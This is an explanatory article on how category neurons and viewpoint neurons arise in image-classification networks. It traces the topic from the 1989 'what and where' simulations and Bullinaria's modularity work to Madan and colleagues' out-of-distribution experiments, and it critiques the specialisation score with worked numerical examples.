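# Category neurons and viewpoint neurons in image-classification networks: how they arise in training and whether they can be induced

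## Background: category, viewpoint and what a neuron responds to

Category neurons and viewpoint neurons are units that emerge in artificial neural networks trained on images of objects. A category neuron responds to one kind of object, such as one model of car, from any angle. A viewpoint neuron responds to one angle, whatever the object. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) described both kinds in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*. They studied convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a common type of network for images, that learned to name an object and the viewpoint of the camera. Networks whose neurons divided more sharply into the two kinds also did better on views of an object that were missing from the training images. The division arose without being designed, whether the tasks shared a network or had separate ones, but it was weaker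 when they shared one.

### From pixels to a neuron's response

A digital image is an array of numbers, one per pixel in greyscale and three per pixel in colour. A convolutional network turns that array into a label through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those in the layer before. The network is named after convolution, which slides a filter, a small block of adjustable numbers called weights, across the image. At each position, the network multiplies every weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products, so the result is large where the image resembles the filter.

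MIT's course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) give an example with a row of ten pixels, where 1 is bright and 0 is dark: 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0. One filter has the weights −1, +1, −1, so it subtracts each pixel's two neighbours from that pixel. The output is 0 −1 0 −1 0 −2 1 −1 0 0. The only positive value is the seventh, at the one bright pixel with dark pixels on both sides, so the filter detects isolated bright pixels.

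After a convolution, the network usually applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues (2021) write it as g(z) = max{0, z} in *Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization to objects in out-of-distribution orientations*, a follow-up study by an overlapping team. In the ten-pixel example, the ReLU leaves a row of zeros with a single 1. Without a nonlinear function like this between layers, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to one linear operation, however many layers it had. After the ReLU, a neuron is either silent, with a response of zero, or active to some positive degree.

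A layer with *k* filters produces *k* new images, called channels, and each filter in the next layer takes all of those channels as input. Later layers can therefore respond to arrangements of simpler features, such as a curve next to an edge. The textbook *Deep Learning* compares one filter to a single node of an ordinary neural network, since a filter can learn to detect only one kind of feature. This is why a whole channel counts as one neuron, even though it holds a separate number for every position in the image.

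ResNet-18, the main 18-layer network in Madan and colleagues' experiments, reduces an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a 7 by 7 grid of numbers per channel by its last convolutional layer. Pooling then averages the 49 numbers in each grid into one. Sakai and colleagues count 512 neurons in this last layer, which matches one per channel. Each image therefore yields 512 responses, and the final, fully connected layer computes a score for each possible label as a weighted sum of them.

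Averaging also makes the response independent of position. In the ten-pixel example, the average output after ReLU is 0.1, and it would still be 0.1 if the isolated bright pixel were anywhere else in a dark stretch of the row. Madan and colleagues saw how much this matters when they removed the final pooling step from a ResNet-18 that had to name handwritten digits in nine possible positions. Its accuracy at naming the digit fell to baseline on combinations of digit and position that were not in the training set. Pooling doesn't help in the same way when a car turns from front to side, because the turn replaces the grille and headlights with doors and wheels. A neuron that responds equally to both views has to get that property from its weights.

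### What training changes

The weights start at random values, so at first the labels are arbitrary. Training improves them by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. For classification the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. When one network had to name both category and viewpoint, Madan and colleagues simply added the two losses:

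L = −log p(correct category) − log p(correct viewpoint)

For each weight *w*, the training procedure calculates how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. It then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Madan and colleagues used Adam, a refinement of this rule that adjusts the step for each weight separately, with a learning rate of 0.001. For the car images, they went through the training set 200 times.

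Both terms of this loss concern the network's final answers, and neither rewards or penalises any particular pattern of response in the 512 neurons underneath. If those neurons divide into two kinds, the division must arise indirectly, from the many small weight changes that training makes to correct the answers.

### The Thunderbird, the Lancer and the grid

Madan and colleagues introduce their study with an example in which the training images show the Ford Thunderbird only from the front and the Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side. The test image shows a Thunderbird from the side, and the correct answer has two parts, "Thunderbird" and "side". Zewe (2022) points out in *Can machine-learning models overcome biased datasets?*, an MIT news article, that a network may misidentify the car even after training on millions of photographs, since more pictures of the front add little information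 about the side.

With these two cars alone, every frontal picture shows a Thunderbird and every side picture a Lancer, so the training images don't determine whether a label refers to the car's model or its angle. A network that could only tell front from side would score perfectly on both tasks in training, but would then label the Thunderbird in the test image a Lancer. Other cars have to appear from several angles, so that model and angle vary independently in at least part of the data.

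A grid lets researchers control how often that happens. Each row is a category, each column a viewpoint, and each cell a combination, such as "Thunderbird, side". Madan and colleagues' car images fill a grid of 25 cells: five car models by five viewpoints, each viewpoint covering 18 degrees of the quarter turn from front to side. The researchers held out five cells for testing, one in each row and one in each column. Every model and every viewpoint still appeared in training, but never in those five combinations. The held-out cells are the out-of-distribution combinations. The cells that supply training images are in-distribution, and their share of the whole grid is the data diversity.

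The number of training images stayed at 3,400, so each combination had 340 images when ten cells were used and 170 when twenty were used. Any benefit from using more cells therefore cannot come from a larger training set. The team rendered its cars with computer graphics because collections of internet photographs do not allow this kind of control, as Madan explains in the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM) video *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations* (2022).

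### Selectivity, invariance and the conflict between the tasks

The same grid can describe a neuron. The neuron's average responses to the images in each cell form a profile of what it responds to. Two properties of this profile matter here.

A neuron's selectivity to category is how much more it responds to its preferred category, the one with the highest average response, than to the others. Its invariance to viewpoint is how little its response to the preferred category changes as the viewpoint changes. Swapping category and viewpoint in these definitions gives selectivity to viewpoint and invariance to category. Madan and colleagues scored all four from 0 to 1. The following profiles use invented numbers for two cars and two viewpoints.

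| Type of neuron | Thunderbird, front | Thunderbird, side | Lancer, front | Lancer, side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category neuron for the Thunderbird | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Viewpoint neuron for the side | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Neuron for one combination | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Neither property is enough alone. A neuron that gives the same response to every image is perfectly invariant but carries no information. The combination neuron in the bottom row responds selectively to the Thunderbird, but only from the front. If every Thunderbird in the training set faces the camera, this neuron lowers the loss as much as the category neuron in the top row does. The two differ only on the held-out image, where the combination neuron barely responds and the final layer loses its evidence for "Thunderbird".

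The upper two neurons make it easy to label the held-out image, a Thunderbird seen from the side. Training on frontal views of the Thunderbird gives the final layer a large weight from the category neuron to the label "Thunderbird", and training on pictures of the Lancer gives it a large weight from the viewpoint neuron to the label "side". The held-out image activates both neurons at their usual strength, so the network gets both labels right, although no training image had both.

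A neuron cannot be both selective to category and fully invariant to it. If it is fully invariant, it responds equally to every car at each viewpoint, so its average response is the same for every car and its selectivity to category is zero. The same is true of viewpoint. Recognising the car calls for selectivity to category and invariance to viewpoint, whereas recognising the viewpoint calls for the reverse. Madan and colleagues describe this as a tension that appears when a network learns the two tasks together. They propose that neurons specialise, so that a layer of, say, 512 neurons can have some suited to the first task and others to the second.

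This argument applies to individual neurons. A final layer that weighs hundreds of responses might recover both labels from neurons with mixed profiles. Madan and colleagues acknowledge that networks could generalise in ways their account leaves out, and they describe their evidence as correlational. Specialisation is sufficient to solve the Thunderbird problem, but how far networks rely on it remains an empirical question.

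### Recordings from the brain

The terms selectivity and invariance came from neuroscience, where researchers had long recorded from single cells while an animal or a person looked at pictures. In 1995 Logothetis and Pauls, in *Psychophysical and Physiological Evidence for Viewer-centered Object Representations in the Primate*, reported on 773 cells in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway, of monkeys that had learned to recognise unfamiliar computer-generated objects. Of these cells, 71 responded to particular views of an object and progressively less as it turned away, while only 8 responded to an object from every viewpoint. Each of the 71 was tuned to a view of a particular object, like the combination neuron in the table, so they are not viewpoint neurons in the sense used here. The best-known invariant cells are outside visual cortex. *Invariant visual representation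 by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings from the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, in eight patients with epilepsy. One unit responded to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, and weakly or not at all to the other 80 pictures. Of 132 units that responded to any picture, 51 showed this kind of invariance to a person, building, animal or object. A brain cell's response can also change while the animal looks at an image. *Dynamics of 3D view invariance in monkey inferotemporal cortex* (Ratan Murty and Arun, 2015) reports that cells there are at first sensitive to viewpoint and moments later signal the object's identity whatever the view. A neuron in ResNet-18 produces only one response per image, so it cannot change from one to the other over time.

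### The open question

None of this explains why training should produce category neurons and viewpoint neurons. The loss does not require them, and on the training images alone, a neuron that responds to a single combination of category and viewpoint can be just as useful. Xavier Boix, the senior author of the 2020 study, raised the question "how did these neurons get there?" with Zewe in February 2022, when the work appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Boix said that no one had told the network to include such neurons in its architecture, yet they emerged from the learning process.

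## 1989 to 2007: networks that learn what an object is and where it is

In the primate brain, a ventral pathway into the temporal lobe identifies objects, while a dorsal pathway into the parietal lobe processes their location. In *Why are “What” and “Where” Processed by Separate Cortical Visual Systems?*, Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn (1989) used small neural networks to test whether this separation has a computational advantage. The networks had to report which pattern was on a grid and where it was, and the researchers divided units between the two tasks by hand. Position played the part that viewpoint plays in later work on category and viewpoint neurons.

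### Nine patterns in nine positions

The input images, described in *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems* (Bullinaria, 2001), were 5 by 5 grids of cells, each on or off. Each image showed one of nine patterns, made by switching on five cells within a 3 by 3 window. The window could sit in any of nine positions in the grid, so there were 81 images, one for each combination of pattern and position.

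The network had 25 input units, one per cell, and 18 output units, nine for the pattern ("what") and nine for the position ("where"). One layer of 18 units connected the inputs to the outputs. These are called hidden units because their values are neither input nor output. In the unsplit version, every hidden unit fed all 18 outputs. In the split version, some hidden units fed only the "what" outputs and the rest fed only the "where" outputs.

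*Evolving Modular Architectures for Neural Networks* (Di Ferdinando, Calabretta and Parisi, 2000) reports that the best split gave 14 hidden units to "what" and 4 to "where", because "what" is the harder task. For example, the middle cell of the grid lies inside the window in all nine positions, but it may be the centre, an edge or a corner of the pattern, so its value reveals little about the pattern unless the network also takes account of the position. Finding the position is easier because, for these images, a network can do it without any hidden units, using one weighted sum of the 25 cells for each position.

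Excluding constant terms, the unsplit network has 25 × 18 + 18 × 18 = 774 weights. The 14–4 split has 25 × 18 + 14 × 9 + 4 × 9 = 612, about a fifth fewer. In *Receptive Field Characteristics That Allow Parietal Lobe Neurons to Encode Spatial Properties*, which shares an author with the 1989 study, O'Reilly, Kosslyn and colleagues (1990) report that the split network nevertheless had less error after a fixed amount of training. In the 1989 study, Rueckl and colleagues found that splitting helped only under some circumstances, and only if both streams had enough units.

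The usual explanation is interference. A weight *w* between the input and a shared hidden unit affects both answers, so its correction has two parts:

∂L/∂w = ∂L(what)/∂w + ∂L(where)/∂w

If the "what" task needs a larger weight and the "where" task a smaller one, the two parts have opposite signs and partly cancel. In a split network, one part is always zero, so the weight can settle at the value that suits its own task.

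Rueckl and colleagues analysed the patterns of weights and concluded that split networks with enough units formed more efficient internal representations. This does not show that the hidden units were category neurons. The split determines where a hidden unit sends its output, but a unit in the "what" stream could still respond to a pattern in only some positions, leaving the output layer to combine several such units. Fourteen units are too few to have one for each of the 81 combinations of pattern and position, so at least some had to respond to several combinations, but they need not have been invariant to position.

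### Experts and a gate

Rueckl and colleagues decided in advance which units would serve which task. In 1991 Jacobs, Jordan and Barto used a design, an ancestor of today's mixtures of experts, in which this assignment is learned during training. Several expert networks each produce an answer, and a gating network determines how much each answer counts. In *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, Jacobs and Jordan describe a later version and apply it to the 1989 images.

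Their system handled one task at a time. At each step it received an image and a signal for the current task, "what" or "where". There were three experts, with 36, 18 and no hidden units, and each received both the image and the signal. The gating network received only the signal. From it, the gating network computed a score *sᵢ* for each expert and converted the scores into shares that are positive and add up to one:

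gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The system's answer was the average of the experts' answers *yᵢ*, weighted by these shares. Training, however, compared each expert's own answer with the correct answer *y\**, and calculated a second set of shares that took the errors into account:

hᵢ = gᵢ exp(−‖y\* − yᵢ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σⱼ gⱼ exp(−‖y\* − yⱼ‖² / 2σⱼ²)

The constant *σᵢ* sets how steeply an expert's share *hᵢ* falls as its error grows. Training then moved each expert's answer towards the correct one in proportion to *hᵢ*, and changed each score *sᵢ* in proportion to *hᵢ* − *gᵢ*, so that the gate's shares *gᵢ* moved towards *hᵢ*.

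Suppose that two experts start with equal shares of 0.5, that σ is 1 for both, and that their squared errors on a "where" image are 1 and 2. The second set of shares, *h*, is then 0.62 and 0.38. The first expert receives most of the correction, and the gate begins to give it a larger share on "where" images. Once that share has reached 0.62 and the first expert's squared error has fallen to 0.5, with the other expert's error unchanged, *h* for the first expert is 0.78. Its lead keeps growing, and the other expert learns less and less from "where" images. The experts "compete" only in the sense that their shares add up to one, so when one expert's share rises, the combined share of the others falls.

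Training compares each expert's answer with the correct one separately so that the experts learn different tasks. If it compared only their averaged answer, every expert would be adjusted to reduce the same remaining error, and they would learn to compensate for one another's mistakes instead.

The expert without hidden units always learned "where", and one of the larger experts learned "what", although one large expert could have learned both tasks, or the two larger ones could have learned one each. The equations suggest a reason. An expert without hidden units can solve "where", and probably learns it quickly because it has fewer weights to adjust, but its errors on "what" stay high, which keeps its share of that task low.

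No one told the system which expert should take which task, but it had a good deal of help. Because of the task signal, it never had to discover that there were two tasks, or which one an example belonged to. The experts were also separate networks from the start, so units in a shared layer did not have to divide between the tasks. Bullinaria notes in *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems* (2007) that it is difficult to set up gated networks without building in a bias towards separate modules. In the earlier *The Evolution of Gated Sub-Networks and Modularity in the Human Brain* (2002), Bullinaria tried to remove this bias and found that the outcome then depended on the error function, as it did in ordinary networks.

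### Bullinaria's objection

That dependence on the error function was the main challenge to the 1989 result, and it emerged from attempts to let simulated evolution choose the architecture. Di Ferdinando and colleagues first had networks inherit both their architecture and their weights. This failed, with more hidden units going to the easy "where" task than to "what" in seven of ten runs. Networks that were good at "where" reproduced early on, and later mutations could not reassign the units. When networks inherited only the architecture and learned their weights by gradient descent, they averaged 12.2 units for "what", 4.7 for "where" and 1.1 for both, close to the best split found in 1989.

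Bullinaria used a similar method, fixing the total number of hidden units and letting evolution set how many served "what", "where" or both. The learning rates evolved too, so that each architecture could learn at its best. When networks with 18 hidden units were trained with the sum of squared errors, the error function of the 1989 study, shared units almost disappeared. When Bullinaria switched to cross-entropy, the loss that Madan and colleagues would later use, nearly all the hidden units came to serve both tasks, and these networks learned faster than the split ones had.

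The size of the difference is clearer in Bullinaria's *To Modularize or Not To Modularize?* (2002), which used 36 hidden units. The best architectures took about 19 simulated years to learn the tasks with squared error and about 10 with cross-entropy. Each year was two passes through the images, so they needed roughly 38 passes with squared error and 20 with cross-entropy.

Bullinaria traces the effect to the output units. Each produces a value *o* between 0 and 1 through an S-shaped function, the sigmoid, whose slope is *o*(1 − *o*). For a target *t*, the correction to a weight is proportional to:

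- (t − o) · o(1 − o) with squared error
- (t − o) with cross-entropy

If an output should be 1 but is 0.5, the squared-error correction is 0.125. If the output is 0.01, the mistake is worse but the correction is only 0.0098, because the sigmoid is almost flat there. Cross-entropy gives corrections of 0.5 and 0.99, so the worse mistake receives the larger correction. When two tasks share hidden units, learning one can push an output of the other to the wrong extreme. With squared error, the output tends to get stuck there, and splitting the network between the tasks prevents the push. With cross-entropy, the output recovers quickly, and the network can use the extra connections that sharing allows.

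Two variants of squared error test this explanation. The first, used in the 1989 study, has targets of 0.1 and 0.9 instead of 0 and 1, which partly keeps outputs away from the flat ends of the sigmoid. The second addresses the flat ends directly by adding 0.1 to the slope, which raises the correction at an output of 0.01 from 0.0098 to about 0.11. Bullinaria ran all four versions with 32 hidden units.

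| Error function | Architecture that evolved | Speed of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, targets 0 and 1 | Split | Slowest |
| Squared error, targets 0.1 and 0.9 | Split | Slow |
| Squared error, 0.1 added to the slope | Unsplit | Nearly as fast as cross-entropy |
| Cross-entropy | Unsplit | Fastest |

The third row is the most informative because it keeps the squared error and removes only the flat ends. Bullinaria also forced each version to use the opposite architecture. All four got worse, but cross-entropy with a split network still beat every form of squared error, so the learning rule mattered more than the architecture. When the error function could evolve as a mixture of squared error and cross-entropy, it became almost pure cross-entropy and the networks stayed unsplit. They stayed unsplit at every size from 9 hidden units, the minimum for the task, to 1,000.

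Even with squared error, doubling the hidden units to 36 made splitting inconsistent in the 2001 simulations. Some populations split and others did not, and a different random seed could be enough to change the outcome. The later simulations, which also let the range of the starting weights evolve, did produce split networks at 32 and 36 units.

### What remained of the 1989 conclusion

Splitting regained its advantage when connections were scarce. Bullinaria limited the share *f* of possible connections between the hidden and output layers. A shared unit uses all 18 of its possible connections and a dedicated unit uses nine, so if a network saves connections only by dedicating units, then with *N* hidden units, of which *n* are shared:

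f = 1/2 + n / 2N

With 72 hidden units, a connectivity limit of three quarters leaves room for 36 shared units, and a limit of one half leaves room for none. The simulated networks followed this pattern closely, with the number of shared units falling almost in a straight line as the limit tightened and staying near zero below one half. Keeping shared units and removing some of their connections at random evidently worked less well. Connectivity in the brain is well below one half, so Bullinaria concluded that separate pathways there make sense after all, though for a different reason from the one the 1989 simulations suggested.

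Whether splitting the network helped also depended on the tasks. Bullinaria trained networks with 200 hidden units to classify points in a square in two ways at once. For one pair of tasks, with two classes in one and three in the other, the unsplit network was best when all connections were available. For another pair, with two classes each, splitting was best at every level of connectivity, although the error function could evolve here too. Bullinaria found no general rule for predicting which pairs of tasks would benefit from splitting. Sharing therefore causes interference, but how much depends on the learning rule and the tasks, and the benefits of sharing can outweigh it.

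These results do not apply directly to category neurons and viewpoint neurons. Bullinaria writes that ordinary gradient descent tends to spread processing over the whole hidden layer, and that modules do not emerge spontaneously. This is compatible with the division Madan and colleagues found, because Bullinaria defines a module by its connections, as a group of hidden units that feed the same outputs. A neuron can feed every output and still respond to one category from every angle, so a layer without modules may contain specialised neurons.

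The networks were also tiny, with 25 input cells and, in most simulations, a few dozen hidden units. Tests on the 1989 images mostly measured how well a network learned its training images. Rueckl and colleagues trained on all 81 images and compared the remaining error. Di Ferdinando and colleagues scored their networks on the same 81, and Bullinaria's 2007 simulations counted the training passes needed to get all of them right. Jacobs and Jordan report which expert network handled which task, but not accuracy on combinations missing from training. Bullinaria does list generalisation among the supposed advantages of Jacobs, Jordan and Barto's gated networks. The sorting tasks required correct answers on new points, but those points came from the same distribution as the training data, and no combination of classes was deliberately left out.

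On such tests, a neuron that responds to only one combination can be as useful as an invariant one. In 2020, Madan and colleagues used a similar task, with handwritten digits in nine positions, but left some combinations out of training.

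## 2020 to 2022: category neurons and viewpoint neurons are measured

A neuron tied to a single combination of category and viewpoint should fail when the network is tested on combinations left out of training. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) ran this test on four sets of images in *On the Capability of Neural Networks to Generalize to Unseen Category-Pose Combinations* and scored the neurons in each network's last convolutional layer. This first version of the study uses "pose" for what the version published in 2022 calls "viewpoint".

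### Four grids of images

Two of the image sets start from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In MNIST-Position, the digit sits in one of nine places on an otherwise empty three-by-three grid. In MNIST-Scale, it has one of nine sizes, with blank space around it. The team left out the digit 9 so that there would be as many digits as positions or sizes. Position and scale stand in for viewing angle because they are easy to control, although changing them never shows a new side of the object.

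The other two sets show vehicles from different directions. iLab-2M has about two million photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable, taken from six directions and five camera heights. The team used six categories (bus, car, helicopter, monster truck, plane and tank) and counted only the direction as the viewpoint. Each category includes several toys against different backgrounds, so a category neuron for buses has to respond to more than one bus.

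In Biased-Cars, the team's computer-generated dataset, each category is a single car model. The cars come in four colours and appear at various distances and under varied lighting, sometimes partly hidden behind trees or pedestrians. The camera's elevation angle ranges from 0 to 50 degrees.

| Image set | Categories | Viewpoints | Combinations | Held out | Training images | Passes through the training set |
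|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Position | 9 digits | 9 positions | 81 | 9 | 54,000 | 5 |
| MNIST-Scale | 9 digits | 9 sizes | 81 | 9 | 54,000 | 5 |
| iLab-2M | 6 vehicle types | 6 directions | 36 | 6 | 70,000 | 50 |
| Biased-Cars | 5 car models | 5 directions | 25 | 5 | 3,400 | 200 |

Every grid is square, so a network that guesses has the same chance of being right on both tasks. The held-out cells follow the pattern of the car grid and are the same for every network trained on a given image set. Holding out these cells caps data diversity at 80% for the cars, 83% for the toy vehicles and 89% for the digits.

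The training cells are also balanced, so that each category and each viewpoint has the same number of cells. Diversity therefore rises in steps of five cells for the cars and six for the iLab toy vehicles. File names in the released code, Madan, Henry and colleagues' *generalization biased category pose* (2022), match these steps, with one training set for 15 of the 25 car cells and another for 12 of the 36 iLab cells. Since the total number of images is fixed, an iLab training set with 12 cells has about 5,800 images per cell, and one with 30 cells has about 2,300.

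All networks started from random weights. Researchers often start from a network already trained on a large collection of internet photographs, but those photographs might have included buses or planes seen from the held-out directions.

Madan and colleagues increased the number of training images until accuracy on the held-out combinations stopped improving, and they chose the number of passes in a similar way. Because the held-out combinations influenced these choices, the absolute accuracies may be slightly too high. This matters less for comparisons between levels of diversity, since within each image set, every level used the same number of training images and passes.

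### From responses to a score

To score a neuron, the researchers first divide its response to each image by its largest response to any image. They then average the results within each cell of the grid. Finally, they subtract the smallest cell average from every cell and divide by the largest resulting value, so the grid's values range from 0 to 1.

Selectivity to category compares two averages from this grid. *P* is the mean of the row for the preferred category, and *R* is the mean of all the other rows:

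S = (P − R) / (P + R)

S is 0 if the neuron responds equally to all categories, 1/3 if it responds twice as strongly to the preferred category as to the rest, and 1 if it responds only to the preferred category.

Invariance to viewpoint depends only on the highest and lowest values in the preferred row:

I = 1 − (highest − lowest)

The specialisation score is the geometric mean of the two:

Γ = √(S × I)

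A geometric mean is low whenever selectivity or invariance is low, so a neuron with perfect selectivity and no invariance scores 0. An ordinary average would give it 0.5.

Two invented neurons show how this works for three cars and three angles. Both grids already run from 0 to 1.

| Neuron | Car | Front | Diagonal | Side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category neuron | Thunderbird | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
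| | Lancer | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| | Third car | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Combination neuron | Thunderbird | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| | Lancer | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| | Third car | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

For the category neuron, the Thunderbird row has a mean of 0.90 and the other six cells have a mean of 0.117:

- S = (0.90 − 0.117) / (0.90 + 0.117) = 0.77
- I = 1 − (1.0 − 0.8) = 0.80
- Γ = √(0.77 × 0.80) = 0.79

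For the combination neuron, the two means are 0.467 and 0.10:

- S = (0.467 − 0.10) / (0.467 + 0.10) = 0.65
- I = 1 − (1.0 − 0.2) = 0.20
- Γ = √(0.65 × 0.20) = 0.36

The two neurons differ much less in selectivity than in invariance. Selectivity averages over the whole row, so one strong cell can make the neuron look selective for the Thunderbird in general. Only the invariance score shows that the response depends on the angle.

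Selectivity to viewpoint and invariance to category are computed with the same formulas, with rows and columns swapped. The larger selectivity determines the neuron's label and which pair of numbers goes into its score. The category neuron's selectivity to viewpoint is only 0.11, so its label is clear. The combination neuron's grid is symmetric, so its two selectivities are equal, and Madan and colleagues count ties as viewpoint neurons. It would be a category neuron if its response to the Thunderbird's diagonal view were 0.3 instead of 0.2.

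### What changed as the training grid filled up

The researchers summarised each network's accuracy as the geometric mean of its accuracy on the two tasks, which is high only when the network does well on both. With five cars and five viewpoints, a network that always names the car correctly but guesses the viewpoint at random scores 45% on this measure, compared with 60% on an ordinary average.

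This accuracy on held-out combinations rose substantially as data diversity increased in all four image sets. Four convolutional designs other than ResNet-18 showed the same trend on the toy vehicles and the cars. Accuracy on each task alone did not always rise steadily, which Madan and colleagues attribute to the random choice of cells.

Accuracy on new images of in-distribution combinations fell somewhat as the training set became more diverse, because having fewer examples of each combination makes the training task harder. Madan (2024) restates the study in a doctoral thesis, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, and stresses that results on in-distribution combinations can therefore mislead. Someone who tested the networks only on those combinations would conclude that the less diverse training set was better.

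The network might do better on held-out combinations at higher diversity simply because it has seen a more similar picture of the same car. At 20% diversity, each car appears from a single direction, which may be 72 degrees from the held-out one. At 80%, it appears from all four other directions, and the nearest is 18 degrees away.

The team tested this by adding viewpoints increasingly distant from the held-out ones. Adding distant views doesn't bring the training images any closer to the test image if the neighbouring view is already in the training set. Held-out accuracy still improved with diversity. In a video about the study, Madan and colleagues say this was one of the results that surprised them, since varied but dissimilar views helped more than similar views with less variety. The number of images mattered less, and adding more helped only up to a point.

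The networks were also tested on car models and directions outside the grid. They had to identify the viewpoint of four new car models, and the model of familiar cars seen from between the side and the back. Accuracy again rose with diversity on both tests. The new car models test viewpoint neurons more strictly than held-out cells do, because the network has never seen these cars from any angle. If it recognized "side" using separate neurons for each of the five training cars, there would be no obvious reason for those neurons to work on a sixth.

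Two further image sets gave similar results, although one was a weak test. UIUC 3D, a collection of photographs of everyday objects, left only 1,700 training images for an eight-by-eight grid. Accuracy on held-out combinations rose with diversity but was low throughout, even when the team used all 4,500 images available outside the held-out cells. The other set, MNIST-Rotation, consists of rotated digits. Madan and colleagues also used it to test two networks designed to handle rotations in a mathematically consistent way, and these too did better with more diversity.

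Like held-out accuracy, the median specialisation score in the last convolutional layer rose as diversity increased, for both category neurons and viewpoint neurons, on all four main image sets. For the cars, the researchers also reported the two parts of the score separately, and invariance changed much more than selectivity. The worked grids suggest that this is partly a property of the formulas, since a neuron that responds to only one combination of category and viewpoint already has fairly high selectivity. It also fits a simple account in which neurons respond to particular views of an object when diversity is low, and respond more broadly as views are added.

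The scores also rose from layer to layer within a network. The team measured this at the highest level of diversity, with 30 cells for the toy vehicles and 20 for the cars. Early layers should have low scores because they respond to edges and textures found in pictures of any car from any direction.

A shortage of neurons cannot explain the increase with diversity. ResNet-18's 512 neurons, unlike the 18 hidden units of the 1989 networks, are enough to dedicate several to each combination, even on the digit grids. A more likely reason is that dedicated neurons become less useful as more of the grid's combinations appear in training. When the training pictures show a car from four directions instead of one, a neuron dedicated to a single combination helps with only a quarter of the car's pictures, while a category neuron still helps with all of them. The experiments did not test this explanation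 directly.

### How much the labels prove

In networks that learned both tasks, about half of the neurons were labelled category neurons and half viewpoint neurons. This split alone does not show that the neurons specialize, because the rule gives every neuron one of the two labels, depending on which selectivity is higher. A neuron with selectivities of 0.31 and 0.30 gets a label just as a neuron with 0.90 and 0.05 does. If the grids contained only noise, either selectivity would be equally likely to be higher, and the split would again be about half and half.

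Other results show that the labels do carry information. When a network learned only one of the tasks, all of its neurons were labeled for that task, which would be practically impossible by chance with hundreds of neurons. At low diversity, the easier task also tended to have more neurons. Madan and colleagues found more category neurons on iLab-2M and MNIST-Scale, where naming the object was easier, and more viewpoint neurons on MNIST-Position, where finding the position was easier.

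The even split also depended on how the researchers weighted the two losses. They tried several weightings and kept the plain sum because it gave the best geometric mean accuracy. Madan reports that the split became uneven with other weightings.

The claim that no one designed the neurons into the network is true only of the architecture, which reserves no neuron for either task. The researchers supplied a category label and a viewpoint label with every image, and the loss rewarded correct answers to both. They also balanced the grid, so that category and viewpoint varied largely independently once there was enough diversity. The network had to report both factors, but the way single neurons represented them emerged without instruction. These experiments do not show whether viewpoint neurons would also form in a network that never received viewpoint labels.

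### What the score can miss

The median specialisation score is better evidence than the split because it reflects how strongly the neurons differ from one another, but it still misses some things, several of them because of the normalisation.

Every grid is stretched to run from 0 to 1, so the score doesn't measure how strong a response is. For example, a neuron might have a response of 1 to red Thunderbirds and 0 to everything else. If a quarter of the pictures in each Thunderbird cell show a red one, the neuron's average is 0.25 in those cells and 0 in all others. Stretching turns these averages into 1 and 0, so the neuron gets a perfect score as a category neuron for the Thunderbird, even though it doesn't respond to three quarters of the Thunderbird pictures.

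Stretching also enlarges noise, because even a neuron whose cell averages differ only by chance ends up with a grid from 0 to 1. By a rough calculation, such a neuron typically scores about 0.25 on a five-by-five grid, so a score of 0.25 may indicate little or no specialisation. The range also depends on the size of the grid, since the highest and lowest of nine noisy values tend to lie further apart than those of five. This makes it risky to compare the digit scores with the car scores.

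A neuron can be useful and still have a low score. Suppose that a neuron responds fully to four of the five cars from every angle and does not respond to the Thunderbird. The final layer can give it a negative weight for "Thunderbird" and get the same information from it as from a neuron that responds only to the Thunderbird. But P is 1 and R is 0.75, so its selectivity is 0.14 and its score is 0.38, only slightly above the combination neuron's 0.36. Madan and colleagues acknowledge that the score assumes generalisation requires neurons selective to a single category or viewpoint.

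Another drawback of the median is that a final layer may not need most of its neurons to be specialised. Fifty excellent category neurons among 512 might be enough to identify five cars, but they would barely affect the median. Researchers separately dispute whether single neurons are the right unit to measure at all. The evidence in that dispute comes from tests of whole populations of neurons and from experiments that switch neurons off.

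The results are also limited because all of the vehicles are rigid, whereas people and animals can change posture. The researchers also list symmetry for further study, which would complicate the scores. If an object looks nearly the same from two directions, a neuron can seem invariant to viewpoint when it isn't.

### Held-out cells in the grid

The main finding is that specialisation and held-out accuracy rise together. How much this explains depends on which grid cells are used to calculate the specialisation score. Madan and colleagues define the grid over all combinations of category and viewpoint, including the held-out ones.

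Suppose the diagonal view of the Thunderbird in the worked example is held out, and the category neuron's response to it is 0.1 instead of 0.8. Selectivity falls from 0.77 to 0.70, invariance from 0.80 to 0.10 and the specialisation score from 0.79 to 0.26. The network is also likely to misname the car in that view. The same failure lowers both the score and the accuracy, so part of the agreement between them comes from how the score is defined.

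Computing the score from the training cells alone would hide the neuron's failure on held-out combinations. Suppose the other two held-out combinations are the Lancer from the side and the third car from the front. The remaining six cells give a selectivity of 0.77, an invariance of 0.90 and a score of 0.83, so the neuron looks like an excellent category neuron.

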